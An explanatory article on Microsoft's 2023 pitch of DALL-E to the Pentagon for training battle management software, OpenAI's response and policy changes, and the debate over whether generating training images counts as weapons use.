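# OpenAI's response to Microsoft's pitch of DALL-E to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool

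## What Microsoft proposed and how it became public

On October 17, 2023, Nehemiah Kuhns, a technology specialist at Microsoft, gave a presentation called "Generative AI with DoD Data" to a U.S. military audience in Los Angeles. In one line, Microsoft suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the command software officers use to follow a fight and direct forces. The line became public on April 10, 2024, when the journalist Jack Poulson, in *Your AI is Your Rifle*, described a large set of training files from the U.S. Department of Defense. Sam Biddle wrote about the slides the same day in The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*. OpenAI responded that its policies forbid weapons use, that it had no part in the presentation and that it had no partnership with defense agencies for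 such purposes.

### DALL-E and the Microsoft–OpenAI relationship in 2023

DALL-E is a family of models that make images from written descriptions. OpenAI revealed the first one in 2021 and let the public try a test version in mid-2022, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its developer service on May 12, 2026, as Notebookcheck reported, and newer image models have replaced them.

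In 2023 customers could get DALL-E from OpenAI or from Microsoft, whose cloud service Azure OpenAI sells access to OpenAI's models under Microsoft's own terms. Microsoft began offering DALL-E 2 through the service by invitation in October 2022. Microsoft's *From Hot Wheels to handling content* used the toymaker Mattel as its example customer, whose designers could use DALL-E 2 to restyle model cars. Microsoft included DALL-E 2 when it opened Azure OpenAI to businesses more widely in January 2023.

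Microsoft could sell these models because it held a licence to them. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, sets out the terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. These investments totalled $13 billion and made it OpenAI's largest investor. Its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property was exclusive, except that OpenAI kept identical rights, and sole rights over certain items, including some relating to artificial general intelligence. Each company could market the technology independently, within restrictions that the regulator left out of the published text, and the two shared revenue from its commercial use. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and the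 regulator concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

Microsoft (2023) said when it announced the January investment that the agreement "enables each of us to independently commercialize the resulting advanced AI technologies". A Microsoft employee could therefore offer DALL-E to a customer without OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI could still earn money from the sale. The companies have since loosened these terms, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive under an agreement it announced in April 2026.

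Microsoft had been courting federal buyers for several months before the pitch. In June 2023 it offered Azure OpenAI to customers of Azure Government, its separate cloud for federal, state and local agencies. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* listed GPT-4, GPT-3 and Embeddings, which all work with text, but not DALL-E. Poulson points to Bloomberg's coverage of the offer, which confirmed that a Pentagon office, the Defense Technical Information Center, would experiment with OpenAI's products. Some military use of OpenAI's technology through Microsoft was therefore already expected that summer, though not the use that Kuhns's audience read about in October.

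### The deck

Microsoft's deck has fifteen slides, most of them a general introduction to OpenAI's models and the Azure products that include them. In the everyday examples near the start, GPT writes a tagline for an ice cream shop, Codex (a model for computer code) turns a request into a database query, and DALL-E gets the prompt "A white Siamese cat".

The ninth slide is the one that made news. Its heading is "Common uses across Defense, Health, Finance, Research and Enforcement", and under it Microsoft listed twelve uses in four groups. Eight of the twelve are analysis and office work, such as drafting reports, answering questions from the public, predicting when machinery will need maintenance and preparing training courses. Two more concern old software, which Codex would document or help to rewrite. The remaining two come under "Advanced Computer Vision Training" (computer vision is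 software that recognizes things in images), and both involve DALL-E:

- For battle management systems, the entry reads: "Using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems."
- For inspection applications, Microsoft proposed having DALL-E make images of moorings and piers in need of repair, from which an inspection tool would learn.

In both entries, DALL-E produces synthetic training data, artificial examples that stand in for real photographs, and a second system learns from them. DALL-E does not run during an operation in either entry. The entries differ in the system being trained, which is a tool that spots a damaged pier in one and a tool for fighting in the other.

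The Intercept describes a battle management system as a suite of command-and-control software that shows military leaders the state of a combat situation and helps them coordinate artillery, identify targets for air strikes and move troops. The Air Force is building one, called the Advanced Battle Management System, as its part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon project to connect all the armed services in one network. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* describes a chain from sensor to shooter that begins with collecting information and ends with "engagement", the military word for attack. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (2025) likewise describes a data network that connects sensors, systems and weapons.

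Poulson takes the DALL-E entry to refer to this program. That is a reasonable guess, since Kuhns worked with the Space Force and the Air Force, but the slide doesn't name a program. It uses only the generic phrase, in the plural, and doesn't indicate what the images would depict.

Higher up on the same slide, Microsoft proposed having Azure OpenAI examine pictures and video footage, both for "surveillance and security purposes" and for science. This entry does not mention DALL-E, which generates images rather than analyzing them. Poulson asked OpenAI about this proposal separately, and the company said it had no evidence of its models being used for that purpose.

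According to a later slide, Azure OpenAI then ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud with the protections of Impact Level 2, the lowest level on the Pentagon's cloud security scale, meant for public or low-sensitivity information. The service also had a provisional "High" authorization from FedRAMP, the federal government's approval program for cloud services. Microsoft tentatively planned to bring it to its government regions by the end of 2023, and asked anyone who needed Impact Level 6, the level for secret data, to contact a representative. Two weeks later the schedule had slipped. Microsoft's *Delivering Cutting-Edge AI Solutions to US Government* (2023), dated October 31, put a first preview for Azure Government in early 2024 and a preview for classified work in summer 2024.

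These limits would have kept real targeting imagery off the service. They probably did less to hinder the idea on the ninth slide, because a request for an invented picture of a runway does not have to contain anything secret, and a customer can copy the images to another system.

The last slide before the closing "Thank You!" is about Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's task force on generative AI. The deputy secretary of defense had created it two months earlier, on August 10, through the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023). It sat within the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and its job, according to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. Microsoft listed warfighting first among the task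 force's possible interests, ahead of business affairs, health, readiness and policy, and noted that it met monthly by invitation. The Intercept reports that the contact on the slide was the task force's mission commander, Captain M. Xavier Lugo of the Navy. The slide directs interested listeners to the task force with a contact address and a link to a Pentagon press release, but it isn't evidence that the task force had seen or approved the DALL-E proposal.

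### The course and the open files

Kuhns spoke at an "AI literacy" course that the U.S. Space Force hosted at Los Angeles Air Force Base. The course was part of a series that the CDAO ran through Tradewinds, its program for buying technology. Tradewinds' *AI Literacy* page describes the intended audience as government personnel who buy AI and decide how to use it. The courses normally included company briefings. At a session in Dayton, Ohio, in June 2023, more than 40 Air Force specialists heard about the work of Scale AI, NVIDIA, Primer AI and others, according to Alia-Novobilski's *AI Literacy Course trains digital experts for the future*.

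Such a talk falls somewhere between a lecture and a sales call, since nobody was there to sign a contract but many of the listeners bought technology for a living. According to Poulson, the other presenters in Los Angeles included Palantir and Scale AI. The Intercept reports that OpenAI also presented. One slide in the welcome presentation, the day before Kuhns's talk, had the question "Why should we care?" and the answer "We have to kill bad guys," according to The Intercept.

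The contractor for the courses was Alethia Labs, a nonprofit consultancy in Virginia. It posted slide decks, agendas, teaching materials and photographs from nine events on its website, where anyone could open them and Google indexed them. Poulson found the files by chance while searching Google for links between two other companies, the AI firm Accrete and the business-records firm The Wire Digital. Poulson calls the episode a leak, though Alethia exposed the files accidentally and no insider passed them on.

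Alethia Labs answered neither reporter and removed the files from its site. A Pentagon spokesperson told Poulson that the documents came mainly from a course for the department's acquisition workforce. Participants had received links so that they could consult the material afterwards, and the way it was stored had left it accessible to search engines. The spokesperson said the CDAO was working with the course provider to fix this. The statement confirms that the files are genuine course material but does not mention the DALL-E proposal. When The Intercept asked about Microsoft's presentation, spokesperson Tim Gorman replied only with a general description of the CDAO's educational work.

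### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft told The Intercept in a written statement that it had pitched the Pentagon on training battlefield software with DALL-E but had not begun to do so. It described the entry on the slide as "an example of potential use cases" that had come out of conversations with customers about "the art of the possible with generative AI". Microsoft declined to attribute the statement to a named person and did not explain why the slide listed a potential use under the heading "Common uses".

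Careless labeling is the most likely explanation. One heading covers all twelve entries, and in 2023 the word "common" was reasonable for chatbots or automatic drafting but a poor fit for battle management. DALL-E 2 had been on Azure for about a year, at first by invitation only, and neither Poulson nor The Intercept found anyone using it this way. The phrase about conversations with customers is harder to dismiss. Microsoft did not say which customers it meant, so the idea may have come from someone in the armed forces rather than Microsoft's sales staff.

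Microsoft had also shown DALL-E to the Air Force before, as an aid to reading overhead imagery. Poulson describes in detail a keynote that the Microsoft executive Jason Zander gave at an Air Force technology conference on August 29, 2023, seven weeks before the pitch. Zander had DALL-E 2 draw a chalk map of the United States as seen from above. Software from Microsoft's partner Synthetaic then used the drawing as a template to search aerial photographs of Milwaukee for real chalk maps, and found one on a school playground. The technique differs from the one on Kuhns's slide because the image guided a search instead of training a model, but it demonstrated to a military audience that an artificial image could help software find a real object on the ground. Microsoft told Poulson that this too was an example of what was possible.

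The deck's only evidence of the battle management proposal is one bullet point. It shows that Microsoft suggested the use to military buyers while OpenAI's usage policy still prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The deck contains no contract, price, test result or delivery date for the idea, and its only sample image is the introductory cat. One slide is titled "Live Demo", but Kuhns probably demonstrated the "Information Assistant", a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, which appears on the slide directly before it.

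The main dates between the pitch and OpenAI's reply are these:

- **October 17, 2023:** Kuhns gives the presentation at Los Angeles Air Force Base.
- **October 31, 2023:** Microsoft sets early 2024 as the date for a first preview of Azure OpenAI in its government cloud.
- **January 10, 2024:** OpenAI removes the words "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses.
- **April 10, 2024:** Poulson and The Intercept publish their reports, which carry Microsoft's explanation and OpenAI's reply.

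## OpenAI's answer and the policy change behind it

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeous sent The Intercept a reply of only a few sentences, two of which Poulson also received verbatim. Besides the points about weapons, the presentation and partnerships, OpenAI said it had no evidence of these uses and had not discussed them with U.S. defense agencies. The Intercept also paraphrases OpenAI as saying it had sold the Pentagon no tools. Most of these assertions are narrower than they first appear, and OpenAI never said whether the DALL-E proposal would break its rules.

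### What OpenAI asserted

Bourgeous wrote that OpenAI's policies forbid using its tools to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property". This matched the usage policy in force that day, but she did not say whether the proposal on the slide violated it. OpenAI could equally have thought that the proposal was forbidden or that training images were harmless.

Poulson had asked about Microsoft's chalk-map demonstration, which had ended at a school playground. OpenAI answered that it had clear policies on privacy and "would not be comfortable with" military surveillance of elementary schools, a use nobody had seriously proposed. It gave no opinion on the battle management entry.

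OpenAI denied involvement in "this presentation", meaning Kuhns's talk. If the denial is true, OpenAI did not help write the slides or approve them. It could still have known that Microsoft was offering OpenAI's models to the government, which Microsoft had announced four months earlier.

OpenAI also said it had not had conversations with U.S. defense agencies about the "hypothetical use cases" in the deck. This does not rule out talks with Microsoft or the contractors that build command software, or talks with the Pentagon about other things, which OpenAI was in fact having. It is unclear which use cases Bourgeous meant. Microsoft's slide had twelve, so read literally, OpenAI was denying that it had discussed even routine office work with any defense agency. She may have meant only the DALL-E entry, since that was the subject of the story.

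The sentence about evidence means something different in each article. In The Intercept, Bourgeous says OpenAI has no evidence of its models being used "in this capacity", which in context seems to mean battle management. Poulson prints almost the same sentence as OpenAI's answer to a separate question about the slide's surveillance entry. OpenAI may have given one stock answer to both questions, or the sentence may never have been about DALL-E. Either way, it describes what OpenAI knew, and the company did not say what it had checked. Poulson also asked roughly when military and intelligence agencies had begun using Azure OpenAI, and OpenAI referred him to Microsoft. Microsoft's statement that it had not begun the battle management work is better evidence, because Microsoft ran the service.

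Bourgeous wrote that OpenAI had not partnered with any defense agency on using its API or ChatGPT "for such purposes". (The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.) The words "for such purposes" are necessary because OpenAI did have a partnership with a defense agency, the Pentagon's research arm DARPA. The sentence also mentions only OpenAI's own products, not Azure OpenAI, the service in Microsoft's pitch.

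The claim about sales is the hardest to assess because The Intercept paraphrases it instead of quoting it. The paraphrase covers only what OpenAI itself sold, not Microsoft's sales or service members' use of ordinary ChatGPT accounts. In January 2024, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* found signs, among the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site, that military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* later summarized a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft as early as 2023. Neither account contradicts the claim that OpenAI had sold nothing.

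### Whether OpenAI spoke at the seminar

The Intercept counts OpenAI among the presenters in Los Angeles, but the three companies that Poulson names do not include it.

An agenda would probably settle this, and the Pentagon told Poulson that course participants had received a link to one. But the files are now offline, and neither article quotes the agenda for Los Angeles. Poulson may have named only the decks that interested him. The Intercept may have seen a document he doesn't mention, or it may have counted Microsoft's deck, which is mostly about OpenAI's models, as coming from both companies. The Intercept updated its article the next day to clarify a point about Microsoft but left the line about OpenAI unchanged. This is slight evidence for its version, because OpenAI had an obvious reason to ask for a correction if the line was wrong.

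OpenAI's denial could be true even if the company spoke at the event, because Bourgeous denied involvement only in Microsoft's presentation. But OpenAI staff would then have addressed military technology buyers while the company's policy prohibited military uses. Its statement about conversations with defense agencies would be true only if those staff had not discussed the uses on Microsoft's slide.

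### The wording before and after January 10, 2024

OpenAI's old usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The Intercept noticed within days that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare", and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* published screenshots of both versions. The old entries also appear in an appendix to a study of AI in wargames from the same month, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

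OpenAI's new policy replaced the list with a general rule against harming yourself or others, followed by examples. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints the rule in full. The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* quotes OpenAI's sentence introducing the new rules, which describes the flexibility it wanted users to have.

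| | Until January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | A list of prohibited activities | "flexibility to use our services as you see fit", within the law and without harm to anyone |
| Physical harm | "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | "injure others or destroy property" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces and war | "military and warfare" | No mention |

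The new text is slightly broader on weapons, since it covers use as well as development. But it has no equivalent to the old wording in the last row, which covered military activity whether or not a weapon was involved.

OpenAI also added a rule against repurposing or distributing output "to harm others", according to the copy on WiredWhite, a website that adopted OpenAI's text as its own policy. This rule sounds closer to the DALL-E proposal than the weapons rule does, because someone would have taken the generated images and used them for another purpose. But OpenAI's examples are of a different kind, such as fraud, spam, harassment and promoting violence, and Bourgeous did not cite the rule.

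The changelog on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the January 2024 revision as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services, and does not mention the military. The next revision it lists is dated January 29, 2025, so the January 2024 wording was in force when OpenAI answered the two reporters in April 2024.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the change in two stages. Spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", because ordinary people around the world now used its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix argued that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, and that OpenAI had named weapons and injury as clear examples. He said these prohibitions applied to the military as they did to anyone else.

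In a later email, Felix said that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the new policy was meant to give "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, expanded on this point at Davos on January 16. In an interview covered by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the company previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out uses that were "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". Her examples were the DARPA work and early talks about helping to prevent suicide among veterans. The bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people remained. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), Makanju also said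 that democracies needed to lead in AI and that OpenAI was concentrating on American security agencies.

The DARPA project is the best argument for the change, because a rule based on how the technology is used handles it better than one based on who the customer is. The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition to build software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws, including in the open-source code that critical infrastructure depends on. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping too. Hospitals and power companies would benefit from such tools at least as much as soldiers, and it is hard to see how excluding them would serve a ban aimed at physical harm.

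But OpenAI had joined the challenge in August 2023, five months before it changed the policy. Either the old rule prohibited the work, and OpenAI was encouraging a use that it denied to its customers, or the rule allowed it, and OpenAI could have continued without deleting anything. The old text supports either reading. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, which could mean that the rule never covered harmless military projects, or that OpenAI considered all military activity dangerous. OpenAI was right to want to resolve this ambiguity, but it could have done so with one sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity and medical work.

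### The objections

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told The Intercept that the new language was "vague and raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement". She found the timing notable, given the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza. Felix had already declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, so a military customer might not be able to tell from the policy whether OpenAI would accept a project.

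Enforcement was also a problem before the change. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce the military ban. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 AI developers and found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules, and that the rules are difficult to enforce in practice. The old ban did make apparent violations easier for outsiders to identify, because a journalist only had to find a military customer using ChatGPT for operations. Under the new rule, the journalist would also have to learn what the customer was doing with it and show that this amounted to harm.

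In *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, published in October 2024, six months after the reply, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its product policy and national security teams formally reviewed each potential use under a framework developed "over the past several months". This process concerned OpenAI's own partnerships, and the company had not mentioned it to either reporter in April.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly disallowed weapons development and warfare, while the new one stressed "flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do, including weapons development, is lawful, so legality is a poor test of safety. This criticism goes too far if applied to the whole policy, because OpenAI still prohibited weapons work even where it was legal. It is stronger for military activity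 that doesn't directly involve weapons, such as planning or intelligence analysis. The old policy had named that category, while the new one left it to the law and the general rule against harm.

Khlaaf's deeper concern was that language models are prone to bias and invention, and that in war their mistakes would make operations less precise and kill civilians. A rule against harming others works best against users who intend harm, and does little about an officer who acts lawfully on a bad answer. A study by Rivera and colleagues offers some support. Five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, played the leaders of eight invented nations over fourteen simulated days. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Because the models were choosing policy without human oversight, rather than generating images of runways, the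 study is more relevant to the general ban that OpenAI removed than to the DALL-E proposal.

OpenAI has since written a clear policy that mentions defense. Its usage policies in force since November 20, 2026 prohibit national security and intelligence uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them, and they still prohibit weapons work. A similar rule in January 2024 would have allowed the DARPA project and required everyone else to seek approval first. OpenAI may not have had the staff or procedures for such reviews at the time, but it could have met its stated aim of clarity without removing all mention of the military.

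### Why the dates matter

Microsoft made the pitch twelve weeks before OpenAI removed the military ban, and OpenAI replied three months after removing it. Bourgeous described the policy in the present tense, which was accurate for April 2024 but did not cover the rule that applied when Microsoft made the pitch. Both reporters addressed that earlier rule. Poulson wrote that Microsoft had been pitching violations of the ban, and The Intercept wrote that OpenAI's policies at the time "seemingly would have prohibited" a military use of DALL-E.

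The reply was consistent with OpenAI's position in January, when Felix and Makanju both said the company would judge military work by whether it involved weapons, injury or destruction. Bourgeous repeated those three criteria. In January Felix had also told The Intercept that OpenAI did not allow its tools to be used for "communications surveillance". Bourgeous left this out, although the deck included a surveillance proposal. He may have done so because the proposal was for images and video rather than communications.

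Battle management systems are military by definition, so Bourgeous could have said that OpenAI's old policy, in force on October 17, 2023, prohibited this use. There would have been no need to argue about whether a training image is part of a weapon. It would still have been unclear whether the policy applied to Microsoft's customers, but OpenAI's own view of the proposal would have been clear.

OpenAI could have said in April 2024 that its old ban had covered the pitch. Poulson even raised the ban, asking whether Microsoft's exemptions for government customers were a way around it. OpenAI replied that it offered no opt-outs from its own policies and that he should ask Microsoft about theirs, but it did not say whether the ban had covered the pitch. Saying that it had would have meant accusing its largest investor of promoting a forbidden use, and could have led people to ask whether the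 same use was now allowed. Those are plausible motives for silence, though there is no direct evidence of what OpenAI was thinking.

The current rule let OpenAI condemn weapons without taking a position on command software. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out this gap to The Intercept in January, three months before anyone outside the course reported on Microsoft's slide.

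## Whether making training images counts as weapons use

Microsoft proposed using DALL-E to generate images to train another program. Whether that counts as weapons use depends on how far removed from an attack a use can be and still fall under OpenAI's rule. The old military ban covered the proposal on almost any reading. The weapons rule in force when OpenAI replied covered it only if software that finds targets counts as part of a weapon. Under OpenAI's current policy, the Pentagon would have to ask for approval.

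### From picture to battlefield

The deck gives no detail beyond its one line, so any account of how the idea would work is a reconstruction. The Intercept suggested that software for detecting enemy targets could learn from a mass of fake aerial images of landing strips or tank columns. Filling in the usual engineering steps, the process for tanks might go like this:

1. An engineer asks DALL-E for thousands of aerial views of tank columns, varying the terrain, weather and camouflage.
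2. The engineer, or another program, draws a box around each tank and labels it.
3. The engineer trains a detector (a program that finds and names objects in images) on the generated pictures and whatever real photographs are available.
4. The detector searches new images from drones or aircraft and sends what it finds to the battle management system, which puts it on a map.
5. An officer looks at the map and orders a strike, asks for a closer look or does nothing.

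DALL-E is used only in the first step, which may come months before the last. Mixing real and generated images in the third step is standard practice, as *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026) describes for detection from drones. To save work on labeling, engineers can tell the generator where to put each object and use the same positions as labels. But *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) notes that generators often fail to follow such instructions for objects as small as vehicles seen from above. The labels then don't match the images.

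Armed forces have a good reason to be interested in generated training images, because varied, high-quality real data for training military AI is scarce, according to *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a month after the pitch. The technique was also more than a year old by then. In *DALL-E for Detection* (2022), a detector for kitchen objects did better when trained on generated images and 70% of the available real photographs than when trained on all 3,837 real photographs alone.

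The Intercept reports that Captain Lugo of the Pentagon's task force, the contact on Microsoft's slide, also suggested in March 2024 that fake images could help train drones to recognize what is below them.

### What Zander's demonstration adds

Jason Zander's chalk-map demonstration came closer to using DALL-E in an operation. Poulson traces the method to Corey Jaskolski of Synthetaic, who had drawn by hand what a Chinese balloon should look like in a satellite image and used the drawing to find the real one over South Carolina. Zander replaced the drawing with a DALL-E picture, and Synthetaic's software returned hundreds of matches from the Milwaukee photographs.

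With a different prompt, the same procedure could look for tanks without anyone training a detector first. That day, Synthetaic began a short Air Force contract to support joint military operations with its search software, though Poulson does not report that the contract involved DALL-E.

DALL-E only drew a chalk map, and Synthetaic's software did all the searching. OpenAI still objected to military surveillance of schools, which suggests that it was judging what someone did with the picture as well as the picture itself. This was an informal remark about privacy rather than a ruling on weapons. But if OpenAI cared what a second program did with a DALL-E image in Milwaukee, it is hard to see why it would not care what a battle management system did with one.

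### The case for a narrow reading

The argument that training images fall outside the weapons rule is stronger than the reporting suggests. Nobody quoted defends it, OpenAI never set it out, and critics describe it only to reject it.

An image generator does not build or fire weapons. An engineer, a detector, a command system and an officer come between a DALL-E picture and an explosion, any of which can change the outcome. If OpenAI's rule covers everything that helps an officer decide where to attack, it also covers weather forecasts, maps and translation. OpenAI would then need another principle to limit it.

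The technique also has many peaceful uses. On the same slide, Microsoft proposed training an inspection tool on DALL-E images of damaged piers, and Vincent and De Schutter (2026), in *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection*, used DALL-E to help train software that finds trash on the seabed. These examples show only that DALL-E isn't itself a weapon. A usage policy covers what customers do with a tool, and training software to inspect piers is a different use from training it to find tanks.

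The best support for the narrow reading is the wording of the old policy. OpenAI had listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples, which suggests that "weapons development" did not include everything in "military and warfare." OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare," saying it wanted to make room for some national security work. If "weapons" covers all preparation for war, that deletion changed almost nothing.

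### The case for a broad reading

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who noticed the gap in January, told The Intercept in April that OpenAI might be distinguishing between creating training data and using it in war. She called this "a spurious distinction" because "the point is you're contributing to preparation for warfighting".

This is a strong moral argument, but it goes further than the weapons rule. Preparation for warfighting includes building barracks and teaching recruits to drive, and is close to what the deleted military ban covered. The argument Suchman made to The Intercept in January is more useful for interpreting the rule. She said that a weapon belongs to a larger system of people and technology that includes command and control, and that it would be disingenuous to support the system while claiming no part in the weapon. On this view, software that finds a target for a missile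 is as much a part of the weapon as the missile's guidance.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor, reached a similar conclusion. She allowed that OpenAI's claim to avoid direct harm could be technically true if its software did not operate weapons, but said that using it in planning or battlefield assessment would affect "where weapons are deployed or missions are carried out". Her point holds for the tank detector, whose purpose is to influence such decisions.

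Brianna Rosen, a visiting fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, said that nobody can build a battle management system without contributing to civilian harm, "at least indirectly". OpenAI's rule also bans using its service to "injure others", but if that ban covered harm as indirect as Rosen described, it would also cover selling fuel to an army. Her second point is harder for OpenAI to answer. She did not see how a company could be confident that its technology would have no violent effects unless governments promised in writing not to harm civilians with it, and she doubted that even such a promise would be legally binding. OpenAI's reply in April cited a rule but did not explain how the company would know whether a military customer was following it.

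People in the defense business also describe training data as part of the arsenal. Poulson found that Scale AI, another company in the Pentagon's course series, had called labeled datasets the "ammo" for "AI wars". That is sales talk, but Lugo made the connection more plainly in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. He described a central service that labels data for military programs, which he said lets a program office concentrate on "building models and integrating those models into the weapon systems". Lugo was talking about labeled data in general rather than DALL-E images, but he was describing the same work as the second and third steps of the tank example.

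Whether making training images counts as weapons use should depend on the detector's purpose. If engineers build it to find things to attack, making its training images is part of developing a weapon in the ordinary sense, just as machining a missile part would be. If it spots flooded roads or tracks friendly trucks, it is military software but not a weapon. Battle management systems do both kinds of work, and Microsoft didn't specify on its slide which kind the images were for. OpenAI could have drawn this distinction in April 2024 without knowing more about the pitch.

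### Three policies applied to the same detector

The table applies each version of OpenAI's policy to the tank detector, and to a tool that inspects piers at a naval base.

| Policy | Tank detector | Pier inspection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Military ban, until January 10, 2024 | Prohibited | Unclear, because the customer is military but the work is harmless |
| Weapons rule, from January 10, 2024 | Prohibited if finding targets counts as part of a weapon | Allowed |
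| Policy in force since November 20, 2026 | Needs OpenAI's approval, and perhaps an exception to the weapons clause | Probably needs approval |

The first row is the easiest to judge. Even if the ban allowed harmless military projects, it still covered a system for finding tanks to destroy.

OpenAI's current policy has a slightly broader weapons clause than the one Bourgeous cited. It prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use" and names conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. A saved copy from October 2025 already had this wording. Neither version defines a weapon, so the argument about the tank detector remains unresolved.

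This question matters less than it did, because OpenAI now also requires approval for any national security purpose. The Pentagon would need that approval whether or not a training image counts as part of a weapon. OpenAI can also grant particular partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The policy does not list those restrictions, so it is unclear whether they include the weapons clause.

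OpenAI's current policy also bars customers from using its models to prepare training material for AI models meant to replace its own, even if they only supply the data and never train the resulting model. This rule would not stop Microsoft's proposal, because a tank detector would not replace an OpenAI product. But it shows that OpenAI regards making training data as a contribution to the finished system, at least when that system is a competitor. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that OpenAI stated this explicitly for competing models but not for weapons.

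### Targeting under the 2026 principles

OpenAI published its national security principles on July 8, 2026, and *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that they apply to its existing work with the Pentagon. The principles address the tank example much more directly than the weapons rule does. OpenAI wrote that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", but that systems need "heightened scrutiny" if they automate much of the targeting process or perform critical targeting functions. Reviewers should consider a system's role in targeting, its "proximity to the use of force" and whether people can manage it effectively. OpenAI also declined to distinguish offensive from defensive operations, since the same capability can serve either.

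A reviewer would find DALL-E alone a long way from the use of force but the detector close to it, since locating the tanks is an early and essential part of targeting them. The principles focus on the system "intended for targeting", which favors looking at the detector.

An officer makes the final decision in the example, which would probably satisfy OpenAI's main condition. The company refuses to support systems that choose and attack targets autonomously without appropriate human authorization. It also wants human judgment to be "meaningful in practice", and warns that people may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. Giving an officer two minutes to check forty detections would be a problem even though the officer was formally in charge.

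OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, announced earlier in 2026, is more permissive than the company's general policy. The text OpenAI released lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Training a detector whose findings go to an officer crosses none of them.

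This is hard to reconcile with a usage policy that prohibits the use of weapons. OpenAI may be treating approved partners as exceptions, or it may be taking the narrow reading, that targeting support isn't weapons use. OpenAI describes the principles as an "evolution in our approach", so they are poor evidence of what Bourgeous meant in April 2024. They do bear out Suchman's suspicion in January 2024 that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations.

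### Whether the images would work

Khlaaf separately objected that the idea might fail. She told The Intercept that a model's accuracy deteriorates "every time it is further trained on AI-generated content". She also doubted that DALL-E, which had trouble drawing the right number of fingers, could depict a realistic battlefield even after extra training.

Her first point describes model collapse, a real problem that mostly affects a different kind of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline of generative models when developers train each generation on more and more output from earlier ones. Errors accumulate with every round, and collapse is inevitable if no real data enters the process. Microsoft's proposal has no such loop, because DALL-E makes the images once and the detector trained on them produces labeled boxes, which nobody feeds back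 into DALL-E.

Mixing in real photographs helps, but is not guaranteed to be enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a mathematical proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This matters more to a developer with an enormous real dataset than to an army with a few dozen photographs of an enemy vehicle.

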